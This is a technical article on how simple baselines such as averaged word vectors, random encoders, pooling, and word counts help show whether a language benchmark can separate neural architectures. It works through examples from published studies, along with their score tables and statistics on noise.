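# Simple Baselines and Language Benchmarks: When a Score Shows That an Architecture Matters

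## What a simple baseline can and cannot show about a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers score and rank machine-learning models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the practice to splitting the data in two, letting developers do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, observe that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it outscores the previous best one. They justify new neural network designs for language in the same way.

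An architecture is the fixed computational plan of a network, as distinct from its size, training data and training procedure. A benchmark score reflects all four, as well as how much of the test a system can answer without the ability its makers meant to measure. Researchers therefore run a baseline, a simpler method on the same test, to help interpret the other scores. Sometimes they deliberately weaken the baseline, for example by leaving out word order or the ability to connect distant words, and measure how far the score drops. If it doesn't drop, the test gives no reason to prefer an architecture that is better at handling what they left out.

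### How a language network moves information between words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then alternate between transforming each token's vector separately and token mixing, which is any operation that lets information at one position in a text affect another position. Without token mixing, a network could not connect a pronoun such as "it" with the noun it stands for.

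The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, mixes tokens by full attention. Each token produces a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all of them vectors. In the notation of Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, the output at position $t$ is

$$x_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}}, \qquad a_{t,i} = \exp\!\left(q_t k_i^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\right)$$

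where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is a weighted average of the values so far, and a value counts for more when its key matches the current query. In an encoder, a network that processes a whole text at once, the sum covers later tokens too. The weights depend on the input, so the network can look in a different place for every sentence. The price is that each new token needs a comparison with every stored key, and the store keeps growing.

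Sliding-window attention starts the sum at $t-w+1$ instead of 1, so each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens. Information can still travel further, because each token in the window already contains information from its own window in the layer below. After $l$ layers, a token can draw on about $lw$ tokens, or some 2,000 for a 32-layer network with a window of 64. Trained transformers also put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, and fail badly if the window excludes them. The usual remedy is to keep these tokens, known as sinks, in the window, so that a window of 64 holds four sinks and the 60 most recent tokens.

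Linear attention keeps the whole history but compresses it. It replaces the exponential with a product $\phi(q_t)\phi(k_i)^{\top}$, which lets the query move outside the sum. The network then needs only two running totals,

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top} v_t, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

and computes $x_t = \phi(q_t)s_t / \phi(q_t)z_t$. The totals never grow, so a long text costs no more memory than a short one, and everything the network will need later has to fit into them.

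Fixed mixing goes further by using the same weights between positions for every text. These weights may be learned or arbitrary. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), one model mixes tokens through a matrix of random numbers that stays fixed from the start of training.

### How a model takes a multiple-choice test

Many language benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and evaluators often score them without letting the model write anything. They feed in the question $x$ and compute how probable the model makes each candidate answer as a continuation. An answer $a_i$ of several tokens gets the sum of their log-probabilities,

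$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P\!\left(a_i^{j} \mid x, a_i^{<j}\right)$$

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. In a zero-shot test the model gets the question alone. In a five-shot test five solved examples come before it.

Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so the raw score favors short answers. Suppose a model is asked where penguins breed and gives "at sea" a total of −9 and "on the Antarctic coast" a total of −20. "At sea" has the higher raw score, but dividing by the answers' lengths of 6 and 22 characters gives −1.5 and −0.9, so the second answer now scores higher. *Multiple choice normalization*, from EleutherAI, describes a similar correction that divides by length in bytes, and the group's widely used evaluation software reports it next to the raw version. The correction can go too far and favor long answers.

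Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six Norwegian models under two defensible setups and got largely reversed rankings. The models had the same architecture and differed only in training text. One setup had the models score the full text of each answer, while the other listed the answers with letters and had them score the letters. The setups also differed in metric, length correction and averaging. Across their experiments, full-text scoring worked better for small models, while the lettered format caught up in larger ones. Architecture experiments often use small models, so a poor choice of format can hide a real difference between architectures.

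A benchmark score is easier to interpret alongside the test's floor and ceiling. The floor is the score a system can get without the ability being tested. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, but the floor is often higher because one answer may be more common than the rest. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes an elaborate network that held the record on a paraphrase test while doing only 10 percent better than a rule that always gave the most frequent answer. The ceiling is the highest score a test allows in practice, and good systems that score near it are hard to tell apart. Scores on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, are now near the ceiling, at about 99.87 percent.

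### The kinds of weak model

Researchers have a rough ladder of weak models to choose from, and each rung lacks something specific.

| Weak model | What it does | What it cannot compute |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Picks an answer at random | Anything that depends on the input |
| Commonest answer | Gives the most frequent answer every time | Any difference between two test items |
| Word counts | Passes the number of times each word occurs to a simple classifier | Word order |
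| Averaged word vectors | Represents a text by the mean of its word vectors | Word order, and so who did what to whom |
| Linear or random projection | Multiplies each word vector by a matrix, learned or random, then pools the results | Word order, if the pooling is a mean or a maximum |
| Network with no token mixing | Runs a deep network on each token separately | Any relation between separate tokens of the input |
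| Fixed mixing | Combines positions with the same weights for every text | Where to look, when that depends on what the text says |
| Short attention window | Uses full attention over recent tokens only | Direct lookup of anything before the window |

The baselines on the ladder are not strictly ordered. Word counts hold more information than an average of word vectors, which blurs together which words occurred, but the vectors add information about word similarity learned from other text. Randomly projecting the vectors and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first and then projecting, since $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Mx_i = M\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\right)$. The projection therefore adds no information and only gives the classifier a longer vector.

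The network with no token mixing is in one respect weaker than one that averages tokens, because it predicts the next token from the current token alone. On a zero-shot test where every prompt ends in "Answer:", it must rank the candidate answers the same way whatever the question. That fits the result in *Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025), where a network of this kind scored no better than guessing. On such a test, the network behaves as a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each test item, such as the answer without the question.

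A full architecture can lose to a weaker one because the weaker one happens to suit the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a fixed-mixing network learned one synthetic task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on another.

### Why an averaging model cannot use word order

Most of the limits in the table are matters of degree, since a clever network can partly work around them. Averaging has one that nobody can train away. Write $e(x)$ for the vector of a word $x$. The model represents a text $X$ of $n$ words as

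$$g(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(x_i)$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so if $Y$ contains the same words as $X$, each the same number of times, then $g(Y) = g(X)$. Any classifier applied to $g$ must therefore return the same output for both texts. If a test consists of pairs whose two items differ only in word order and have different correct answers, the model can get at most one item in each pair right, so its accuracy is at most one half.

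Dasgupta and colleagues built such a test for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails itself and contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman." Their averaging model scored exactly 50.0 percent on pairs like these. On a variant that swapped "more" for "less", it scored 30.24 percent, which means that it answered "neither" for about 40 percent of the pairs and got both the entailments and the contradictions among them wrong.

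Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same test to InferSent, a sentence encoder that reads words in sequence and had been the strongest of its kind. It scored 50.37 percent. When they retrained it from scratch with 40,000 comparison sentences added to its usual data, it got essentially all the comparisons right and kept its accuracy of about 85 percent on the ordinary test. InferSent's architecture can therefore represent word order. Its first failure came from the training data, in which two sentences with many words in common rarely contradict each other. Although both models scored about 50 percent, only the averaging model's score follows from its architecture.

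The limit affects a benchmark score only if the benchmark contains items that depend on word order, and many popular benchmarks contain few. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) reports that shuffling the words of every training sentence lowered the scores of two well-known language-inference models by only 2 to 3 points on the standard test. An averaging model can come close to trained encoders on data like that. This is consistent with the proof above, which caps the score at one half only on pairs that differ only in word order.

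Beating an averaging model does not show that a model uses word order either. Averaging also loses information about which words were present, so a rival may score higher because it represents single words better. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest looking instead at how differently a model treats the two members of a reordered pair. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), a later study of the same comparisons, explains that an average must treat both members alike, so any difference has to come from information about how the words relate.

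### What follows from a match, and from a failure

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the step from a score to a larger claim as an inference with a missing premise. The score alone supports a claim about performance on that test. To conclude that a part of the architecture matters for language, a researcher must add assumptions and give evidence for them. A weak baseline is evidence about one of these assumptions, that the test requires that part.

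If a weak model matches a strong one, the benchmark does not separate their architectures, meaning that their scores do not differ by more than the noise. This result applies to models of that size, with that amount of training and that method of scoring. It does not show whether the part the weak model lacks would matter on another test or in larger models, or how the strong model gets its answers. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took language-inference items that a weak model could answer and rewrote the context sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model with access to the whole item usually followed the change, with accuracies of 75 to 90 percent for every type of edit except one, where its accuracy was 42 percent. The model had learned to use the context even though a shortcut was available.

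A weak model's failure rules out one easy route to a high score, but others may remain. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) illustrates this with an absurd dataset in which the first sentence of each pair is just the correct label, "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction". A model given only the second sentence scores at chance, as it would on a hard, well-made test, but a model that reads both can score 100 percent. A failed baseline also does not prove that the full architecture is necessary. If averaging fails and full attention succeeds, something in between, such as fixed mixing or a short window, might do equally well.

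Both inferences assume that the weak model was carefully tuned. A gain over a strong baseline may not carry over to a weaker one, though reviewers often ask for strong baselines because they expect it to. Two systems with equal scores can have different weaknesses, and a component that repairs the main fault of one may do little for the other. Merity (2017), in *Backing off towards simplicity*, criticizes researchers for tuning their own model at length while copying the baseline's score from an old paper, so that the reported gain partly measures tuning. Merity recommends taking a simple, fast model, improving it as far as possible, and then adding components one at a time. This advice is particularly relevant to a deliberately weak model, which may fail because of its learning rate if nobody tuned it.

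### Putting numbers on the distance

Most weak models land somewhere between the floor and the strong model. A plain ratio of the two scores flatters them, because part of both scores comes free. The better measure is the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{simple score} - \text{floor}}{\text{full model's score} - \text{floor}}$$

Correcting for guessing can make a large difference. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues report "recovery" as the plain ratio of a model's score to the original model's score. One of the linear-attention models in their comparison scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, and the original model scored 65.5 percent, which gives a recovery of 36.9 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the share of the gap between guessing and the original model that it recovered is slightly below zero.

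The noise needs a number as well. For an accuracy $p$, written as a fraction, on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In an invented example, a full-attention model scores 45 percent on a four-option test of 1,000 questions, and a fixed-mixing model scores 40 percent. The ratio of the scores is 89 percent, and the share of the gap recovered is (40 − 25)/(45 − 25), or 75 percent. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the errors are independent. The five-point difference is 2.3 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the test does distinguish the models. But the estimate of the share is imprecise, and anything from about 55 to about 95 percent is compatible with the data. When the full model scores only two or three points above chance, the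 share is almost meaningless.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers HumanEval, a smaller test with 164 programming problems. At 50 percent accuracy, its standard error is about 4 points, and two models' overall scores must differ by about 11 points to be told apart. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers that to about 8, because models tend to fail on the same problems and the shared difficulty cancels out. Published rankings often ignore this uncertainty. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, rechecked nine models ranked by MMLU score and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not statistically significant.

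*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error suits the wider population but is too large for the fixed set. It also leaves out a source of noise that affects claims about architectures. The same architecture, trained again from a different random start, will score a little differently, and measuring that variation requires repeated training runs.

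### A worked case: logical entailment

Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) included weak models in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* for a reason they stated in advance. The task is to decide, given two formulas of propositional logic $A$ and $B$, whether $B$ must be true whenever $A$ is. For example, "p and q" entails "q", but "q or r" does not entail "r". The letters have no meaning of their own, so the answer depends only on the structure of the formulas.

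In a naive sample of formulas, a model could partly guess the answer from the first formula alone. Its main connective was "and" in 35 percent of the true entailments and 20 percent of the false ones. The team therefore built the data in groups of four formulas such that $A_1$ entails $B_1$ and $A_2$ entails $B_2$, but $A_1$ does not entail $B_2$ and $A_2$ does not entail $B_1$. Every formula then appears once in a true item and once in a false one, so a model that sees only one formula of the pair can't do better than chance.

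They then trained two averaging models, one with a linear classifier and one with a small neural network on top, and said that the scores would serve as "an indication of the difficulty of the dataset". The half-marks proof does not apply here, because true and false items differ in more than order, so the averaging score had to come from experiment. The table gives accuracies on two test sets of 5,000 items each, the harder of which has longer formulas. Guessing gives 50, and the last column uses the best model as the full model.

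| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Share of the gap recovered, easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, linear classifier | 51.4 | 50.0 | 3% |
| Averaging, neural classifier | 57.1 | 51.0 | 15% |
| Transformer | 56.8 | 50.8 | 14% |
| Convolutional network | 59.7 | 52.6 | 20% |
| LSTM encoder (reads symbols in sequence) | 68.3 | 58.1 | 38% |
| TreeLSTM (follows the formula's parse tree) | 77.8 | 74.2 | 57% |
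| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6 | 96.7 | 100% |

PossibleWorldNet, the team's own design, also follows the parse tree. It evaluates both formulas in up to 256 random "worlds", imitating the logical definition of entailment.

The averaging models worked as a check on the dataset. They scored a little above chance, so some regularity in the symbols remained despite the careful construction. One candidate is the number of letters in $B$ that are absent from $A$, which still averaged 1.25 in true items and 1.60 in false ones. But the leak is small, and the better architectures scored far above the averaging models. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the test clearly separates the sequence reader from averaging, and the tree-based models from the sequence reader.

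The transformer tied with an average of symbol vectors, and Evans and colleagues concluded that the architecture does not capture the hierarchical structure of logical expressions precisely enough. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that, under the conditions they tested, the transformer learned nothing useful beyond what averaging picks up. They trained small networks from scratch on 100,000 examples, tried a limited grid of settings with three random starts each, and kept whichever version did best on validation data. InferSent's score of about 50 percent on reordered sentences looked like equally strong evidence against that model until its training data changed.

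## Averaged and randomly projected word vectors against trained sentence encoders

By the mid-2010s, researchers who classified text with neural networks mostly used architectures that take word order into account. A recurrent network reads the words one at a time and updates an internal state after each. The most common kind, the LSTM, uses learned gates to control what the state keeps. A convolutional network applies learned filters to each short sequence of neighboring words, and a recursive network combines words along the sentence's parse tree. These architectures beat plain averages of word vectors on the benchmarks used at the time, and many researchers took the gains as evidence that modeling order and syntax helps.

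### A deep network on top of an average

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, pointed out that the stronger networks differed from an average in a second way. They applied nonlinear transformations, whereas the classifier on top of an average was usually linear. To separate the two effects, the team built the Deep Averaging Network. It averages the word vectors into a single vector $z_0$ and passes that through a few ordinary layers,

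$$z_i = f(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

before a linear classifier reads the last one. Everything after the first step depends only on the average, so the network cannot use word order. The extra layers help because they magnify small differences. Replacing "awesome" with "underwhelming" in a sentence about a film barely moves the average, but the gap between the two sentences grows with each layer.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, a classifier applied directly to the averaged word vectors got 83.6 percent of the positive-or-negative judgments right. The Deep Averaging Network got 86.3 percent, and a Tree-LSTM, which follows the parse tree, got 86.9. Adding a few layers on top of the average therefore closed most of the gap with the Tree-LSTM. The Deep Averaging Network took 136 seconds per pass through the training data on a single processor core,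 compared with 2,452 for a convolutional network.

The averaging network learned to treat "not" as a negative word, which fails on phrases like "not bad". Iyyer and colleagues collected 92 treebank sentences containing both a negation and "but", expecting a recursive network to do better on them. It scored 51.1 percent on the five-point sentiment scale, and the averaging network scored 53.3. Only the recursive network could represent negation, but it classified only 20 of the 48 positive sentences correctly, compared with 18 for the averaging network.

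### Seventeen datasets and four ways of pooling

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, extended the comparison to 17 datasets, covering document classification, sentence matching, short-sentence classification and the tagging of single words. Their models turn a text of $L$ words with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_L$ into one vector by pooling, an operation with no weights to learn. The four versions are

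$$z^{\text{aver}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i, \qquad z^{\text{max}}_j = \max_{1 \le i \le L} v_{ij}, \qquad z^{\text{concat}} = \left[z^{\text{aver}};\, z^{\text{max}}\right]$$

$$z^{\text{hier}}_j = \max_{1 \le i \le L-n+1} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{i+n-1} v_{kj}$$

where $j$ runs over the components of the vectors. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each component, so a word with small values everywhere has no effect on the result. Like averaging, it ignores order. Hierarchical pooling averages each window of $n$ neighboring words and then takes the maximum over the windows, so it registers which words stand near each other. It remains blind to order inside a window. Shen and colleagues illustrate the importance of order with "not really good" and "really not good", and a window covering just those three words gives both phrases the same average.

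The pooling step has no weights, but the rest of the model does. The team started from GloVe vectors, which other researchers had computed from a very large body of text. They adjusted these vectors during training, either directly or through an extra layer, and also trained a small neural classifier on the pooled vector.

On Yahoo Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics, the concatenated version scored 73.53 percent. The comparison table lists an LSTM at 70.84 and a 29-layer convolutional network at 73.43. With 60,000 test questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.2 points, so pooling tied with the deep network. On AG News (four news topics), pooling scored 92.66, against 91.27 for the deep network. The pooling model for Yahoo Answers had 61,000 parameters besides its word vectors and took 63 seconds to train, while the LSTM had 1.8 million and took 598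 seconds.

Results were similar on tasks that match pairs of sentences. On SNLI, a test of natural language inference, max pooling scored 83.8 percent and the LSTM 80.6. Shen and colleagues suggest that aligning the words of the two sentences is usually enough to answer. Other researchers later found cues in SNLI's second sentences that reveal many of the answers, which would also favor a word-based model.

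Sentiment was harder for pooling. On Yelp reviews labeled positive or negative, the concatenated version scored 93.76 percent and the LSTM 94.74. Hierarchical pooling reached 95.81, level with the deep convolutional network. Much of what the order-blind versions missed was therefore in short phrases such as "just okay" or "not great". The gap was wider on short sentences. On the positive-or-negative version of SST, pooling scored 84.3 percent and a one-layer convolutional network 88.1. On the five-way version, pooling scored 46.1 and the Tree-LSTM 51.0. A long review has many words that express the same sentiment, so a misread negation matters less than it does in a sentence of 19 words.

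Pooling has no direct counterpart for tagging, in which a model labels each word, for example as part of a person's name. For those tasks the team used a standard sequence labeler that tagged each word from only its own vector and the neighboring labels. It scored 86.28 on recognizing names, and an LSTM-based tagger scored 90.10.

### How strong were the rivals?

Shen and colleagues took the LSTM's score of 70.84 on Yahoo Answers from a 2015 paper, a habit that Merity criticized. The LSTM they trained themselves on the same data for another experiment scored 72.78, which shrinks pooling's lead from 2.7 points to under one. The AG News comparison has a similar weakness. It includes an LSTM with 86.06 percent accuracy, but the table of earlier results in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) includes a standard LSTM from 2017 with an error rate of 6.50 percent, or 93.5 percent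 accuracy, slightly above the best pooling score.

The same table lists DPCNN, a convolutional network from 2017, at 76.1 percent on Yahoo Answers and 97.4 percent on the two-way Yelp test, compared with 73.5 and 95.8 percent for pooling. These gaps are more than ten times the standard error, so even before large-scale pretraining, both benchmarks could separate pooling from a strong network that used word order. Shen and colleagues showed that pooling matched the particular networks in their comparison, several of which were weak examples of their type.

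Their other experiments give firmer evidence about what a model needs to score well on the topic tests. A pooling model with ten numbers per word vector scored 72.62 percent on Yahoo Answers, compared with 73.31 percent for 1,000 numbers and 64.05 percent for three. With so few numbers per word, a model can record roughly which topics a word suggests and not much else. The team also looked up the words with the largest values in single components of a max-pooling model's word vectors, and found groups such as political terms and sports names. One group consisted of chemistry terms, although Yahoo Answers has no chemistry label.

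### Shuffling the training words

Comparing an LSTM with an average of word vectors changes several things at once, including the number of parameters and how easily the model trains. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a test that kept the architecture fixed. They trained one LSTM on normal text and another on the same text with the words in each sentence shuffled, then tested both on normal text. The second LSTM gets the same words and labels but cannot learn rules that depend on word order. If it does as well as the first, whatever the first learned about word order did not improve its score.

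| Dataset | Trained on normal text | Trained on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topic) | 72.78 | 72.89 |
| SNLI (inference) | 78.02 | 77.68 |
| Yelp, two-way (sentiment) | 95.11 | 93.49 |

The differences on Yahoo Answers and SNLI are within the noise. The Yelp test has 38,000 reviews, and its drop of 1.62 points is more than nine standard errors. The shuffled LSTM's score was also almost equal to average pooling's 93.59, as it should be if word order was the LSTM's main advantage.

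The test is good evidence that topic labels in Yahoo Answers hardly depend on word order, and it agrees with the experiment on ten-number vectors. The SNLI result is less secure because this LSTM scored 78 percent on SNLI, while InferSent, the trained encoder that failed the reordering test in the previous section, scored about 85. An LSTM that has learned little from word order loses little when the words are shuffled, so the result depends on the LSTM as well as on SNLI.

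A drop may also occur because the shuffled model first sees normal sentences at the test and they are unfamiliar. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), which studies shuffling with a large pretrained model, describes a case of this. After fine-tuning on shuffled examples, a model pretrained on normal text did worse on three tests than one pretrained on shuffled text. The study's explanation is that the first model represented shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so its fine-tuning examples no longer resembled the test.

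### Encoders that nobody trained

Shen and colleagues' pooling models still learned from up to 1.4 million labeled texts. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) removed that training too. They compared trained sentence encoders with the same word vectors passed through random, untrained parameters, and concluded that the trained encoders gained surprisingly little.

The comparison used SentEval, a collection of tasks for evaluating sentence vectors. The evaluator freezes the encoder, computes a vector for each sentence and trains only a simple classifier on those vectors. The tasks cover film and product reviews, question types, paraphrase and inference. Because the encoder never adapts to the task, a high score should mean that its vectors are useful in general.

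Wieting and Kiela tried three random encoders, all on top of pretrained word vectors. The simplest multiplies each word vector $e_i$ by a random matrix $W$ and pools the results:

$$h = \text{pool}(We_1, We_2, \dots, We_n)$$

A second is an LSTM left at its random starting weights. The third is an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random connections,

$$\tilde{h}_i = f(W^{\text{in}} e_i + W^{h} h_{i-1} + b), \qquad h_i = (1-\alpha)h_{i-1} + \alpha \tilde{h}_i$$

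scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades over time and does not build up. The last two read the sentence in order, so their vectors do contain some information about word order, though no training has shaped it for any purpose.

The trained encoders were InferSent, which learned from hundreds of thousands of labeled inference pairs, and SkipThought, which learned to predict the sentences around a given one in books. On film-review sentiment, the best random encoder scored about 78 percent and InferSent about 80. On deciding whether a sentence is subjective, both scored about 93. InferSent's largest lead among the classification tasks was on product reviews, where it scored about 83 and the best random encoder about 80. SkipThought fell below the best random encoder on several tasks.

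### Vector length and ready-made word meaning

Earlier studies compared trained encoders with averaged word vectors and found a much larger gain, but the vectors they compared differed in length. An average of GloVe vectors has 300 numbers, while InferSent produces 4,096, so a classifier for a two-way task fits 301 weights in one case and 4,097 in the other. Points that no plane can separate in a space with few dimensions are often easy to separate in one with more. Part of the trained encoder's lead came from the length of its output. Wieting and Kiela's random encoders, which also produced 4,096 numbers, improved on the plain average for most tasks.

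How a random projection helps depends on the pooling. If the encoder averages the projected vectors, the projection adds no information, as the previous section explained, so a linear classifier can express nothing more with the longer vector than with the original 300 numbers. If the encoder takes the maximum instead, each output measures how far the farthest word lies along one random direction, given by a row of $W$. With 4,096 directions, the outputs describe the outline of the sentence's word vectors, while an average records only their center.

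The word vectors also contribute a lot to the scores. When Wieting and Kiela replaced the pretrained vectors with random ones, scores fell by 5.4 points on average, which is more than InferSent's lead over random encoders on the tasks above. Iyyer and colleagues had already found that random starting vectors lowered their network's sentiment score by about three points. They also trained a linear classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, using only the GloVe vectors of 3,000 words, and it classified over 95 percent of 1,000 other words correctly. A model that averages these vectors therefore already has much of the information it needs to classify sentiment.

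Random word vectors lose only a few points because they still record which words are present. Random vectors of a few hundred numbers are nearly at right angles to one another, so their sum works as a compressed word count. Pretrained vectors also encode similarity between words, so a classifier that has seen "dreadful" in training can apply what it learned to "atrocious".

Shen and colleagues also found evidence of how much word vectors contribute to accuracy. They restricted how far a model's other weights could move from their random starting values, and in the extreme case did not train those weights at all. As long as the word vectors could still change, both a pooling model and a convolutional network reached about their normal accuracy on AG News. Accuracy on this test therefore may not show whether a convolutional network's filters were trained.

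### What pretrained models later scored on the same tests

BERT, a better model that soon followed, provides a test of whether these results mean that the benchmarks are too easy to show improvement. It is a transformer that Google pretrained in 2018 to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on the task itself. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* gives its error rates on five of the document datasets, which the table converts to accuracies. The pooling column takes the best of the four versions, which slightly favors pooling. The share of the gap uses BERT as the full model and random guessing as the floor.

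| Dataset (classes) | Best pooling | 29-layer convolutional network | Fine-tuned BERT | Share of the gap recovered by pooling | Drop in errors from pooling to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (10) | 73.53 | 73.43 | 77.58 | 94% | 15% |
| AG News (4) | 92.66 | 91.27 | 94.75 | 97% | 28% |
| Yelp, two-way (2) | 95.81 | 95.72 | 97.72 | 96% | 46% |
| Yelp, five-way (5) | 63.79 | 64.26 | 69.94 | 88% | 17% |
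| DBpedia (14) | 98.57 | 98.71 | 99.29 | 99% | 50% |

Pooling achieves nearly all of the improvement over the floor on most of these tests. Yet BERT beats pooling by many standard errors on every test, and makes about half as many mistakes on two of them. The 29-layer convolutional network had only tied with pooling on Yahoo Answers, although a score four points higher was achievable.

DBpedia, where the task is to classify what kind of thing an encyclopedia entry describes, comes closest to being saturated. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.33 percent for BERT, 99.27 for RoBERTa and 99.31 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with half as many layers. Since halving the layers barely changes accuracy, DBpedia scores will not show much about a new architecture. AG News is nearly as saturated, with the three models between 94.3 and 94.7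 percent.

The sentence tasks are not trivial. On MultiNLI, a broader successor to SNLI, max pooling scored 68.2 percent in Shen and colleagues' 2018 comparison, against 66.9 for an LSTM. Three years later, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* reported 86.1 for a pretrained RoBERTa. Max pooling had covered about two thirds of the distance from chance to RoBERTa's score. The near tie in 2018 was weak evidence about MultiNLI, because neither model could do most of what the test required.

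These later gains do not show that word order was the missing ingredient, because pretraining also gives a model far more knowledge of words. The same study pulled the two apart by pretraining copies of RoBERTa on altered text and then fine-tuning each on normal task data:

| Pretraining | MultiNLI | SST, two-way | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 82.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
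| Normal text, no information about word positions | 63.4 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| None (random starting weights) | 65.7 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

PAWS tests paraphrase detection with sentence pairs that share most of their words, some of which differ mainly by a swap. A model without word positions can't tell such sentences apart and scores little better than chance. On SST it scores 83.2, close to the 84.3 that Shen and colleagues got by pooling GloVe vectors. On MultiNLI it does worse than pooling, so removing the position information seems to have disrupted learning as well as hidden word order. The full 23-point difference therefore overstates the value of word order on MultiNLI.

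The shuffled row is more informative. A model pretrained only on scrambled sentences lost three or four points on MultiNLI and SST. It could still learn about word order during fine-tuning, so the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning examples too. Some models still scored above 80 percent on MultiNLI, though accuracy fell noticeably on most tests. Most of the gap between pooling and pretrained models on MultiNLI can therefore come from better information about which words go together, with word order adding several points. The contribution of word order is the relevant part for an architecture study, and comparing 68 with 86 does not isolate it.

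*Out of Order* (2020) shuffled the words in test items given to fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers. It used tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and only items the classifiers had answered correctly before shuffling. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, shuffling reduced accuracy from 100 to 51 percent, the level of guessing. On RTE, an inference test, accuracy fell to 76 percent. Shuffling affected the classifiers for SST and a question-answering task least. A shuffled sentence about a film still contains words like "masterpiece" or "tedious", which are usually enough to determine the label.

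### Word counts against large language models

The oldest baseline, a linear classifier on word counts, is still in use. In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025) compared three such classical methods with four BERT-type models and five open large language models of seven or eight billion parameters. The classical methods used TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many documents. The researchers fine-tuned all the neural models on each of 22 datasets and reported macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

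| Dataset | Best word-count method | Best BERT-type model | Best large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (topic) | 89.8 | 87.4 | 90.4 |
| WOS-5736 (scientific field) | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| AG News (topic) | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Subj (subjective or not) | 89.1 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| SST, two-way (sentiment) | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| TREC (question type) | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

Cunha and colleagues report that the large models outperform the classical methods by about 7 percent on average. Comparing the best method of each kind on every dataset gives a larger gap, about 11 points. The gap is much larger on short texts. On the nine datasets whose texts average under 30 words, the best large language model leads the best word-count method by an average of 18 points, compared with about 6 points on the other 13 datasets. Shen and colleagues noticed the same pattern with pooling,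 and it has held through several generations of stronger models.

TREC also shows how much pretrained word vectors help. Shen and colleagues' average-pooling model got 92.2 percent of TREC questions right, while word counts reached a macro-F1 of 68.8. The measures and data splits differ, but the gap is large enough that the vectors probably explain most of it. TREC has about 6,000 questions of ten words each, so many words in a test question never occur in training, and a word-count method cannot use them.

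Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) report results more favorable to classical methods in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*. They trained Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs in each class, on about 10,000 labeled texts per task, while most of the language models got no labeled examples. On AG News, Naive Bayes scored 89.1 percent, an open 27-billion-parameter model 89.0 and a 397-billion-parameter one 84.8. On Amazon reviews, where the language models may have already seen the test data, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 97.8 and Naive Bayes 88.2.

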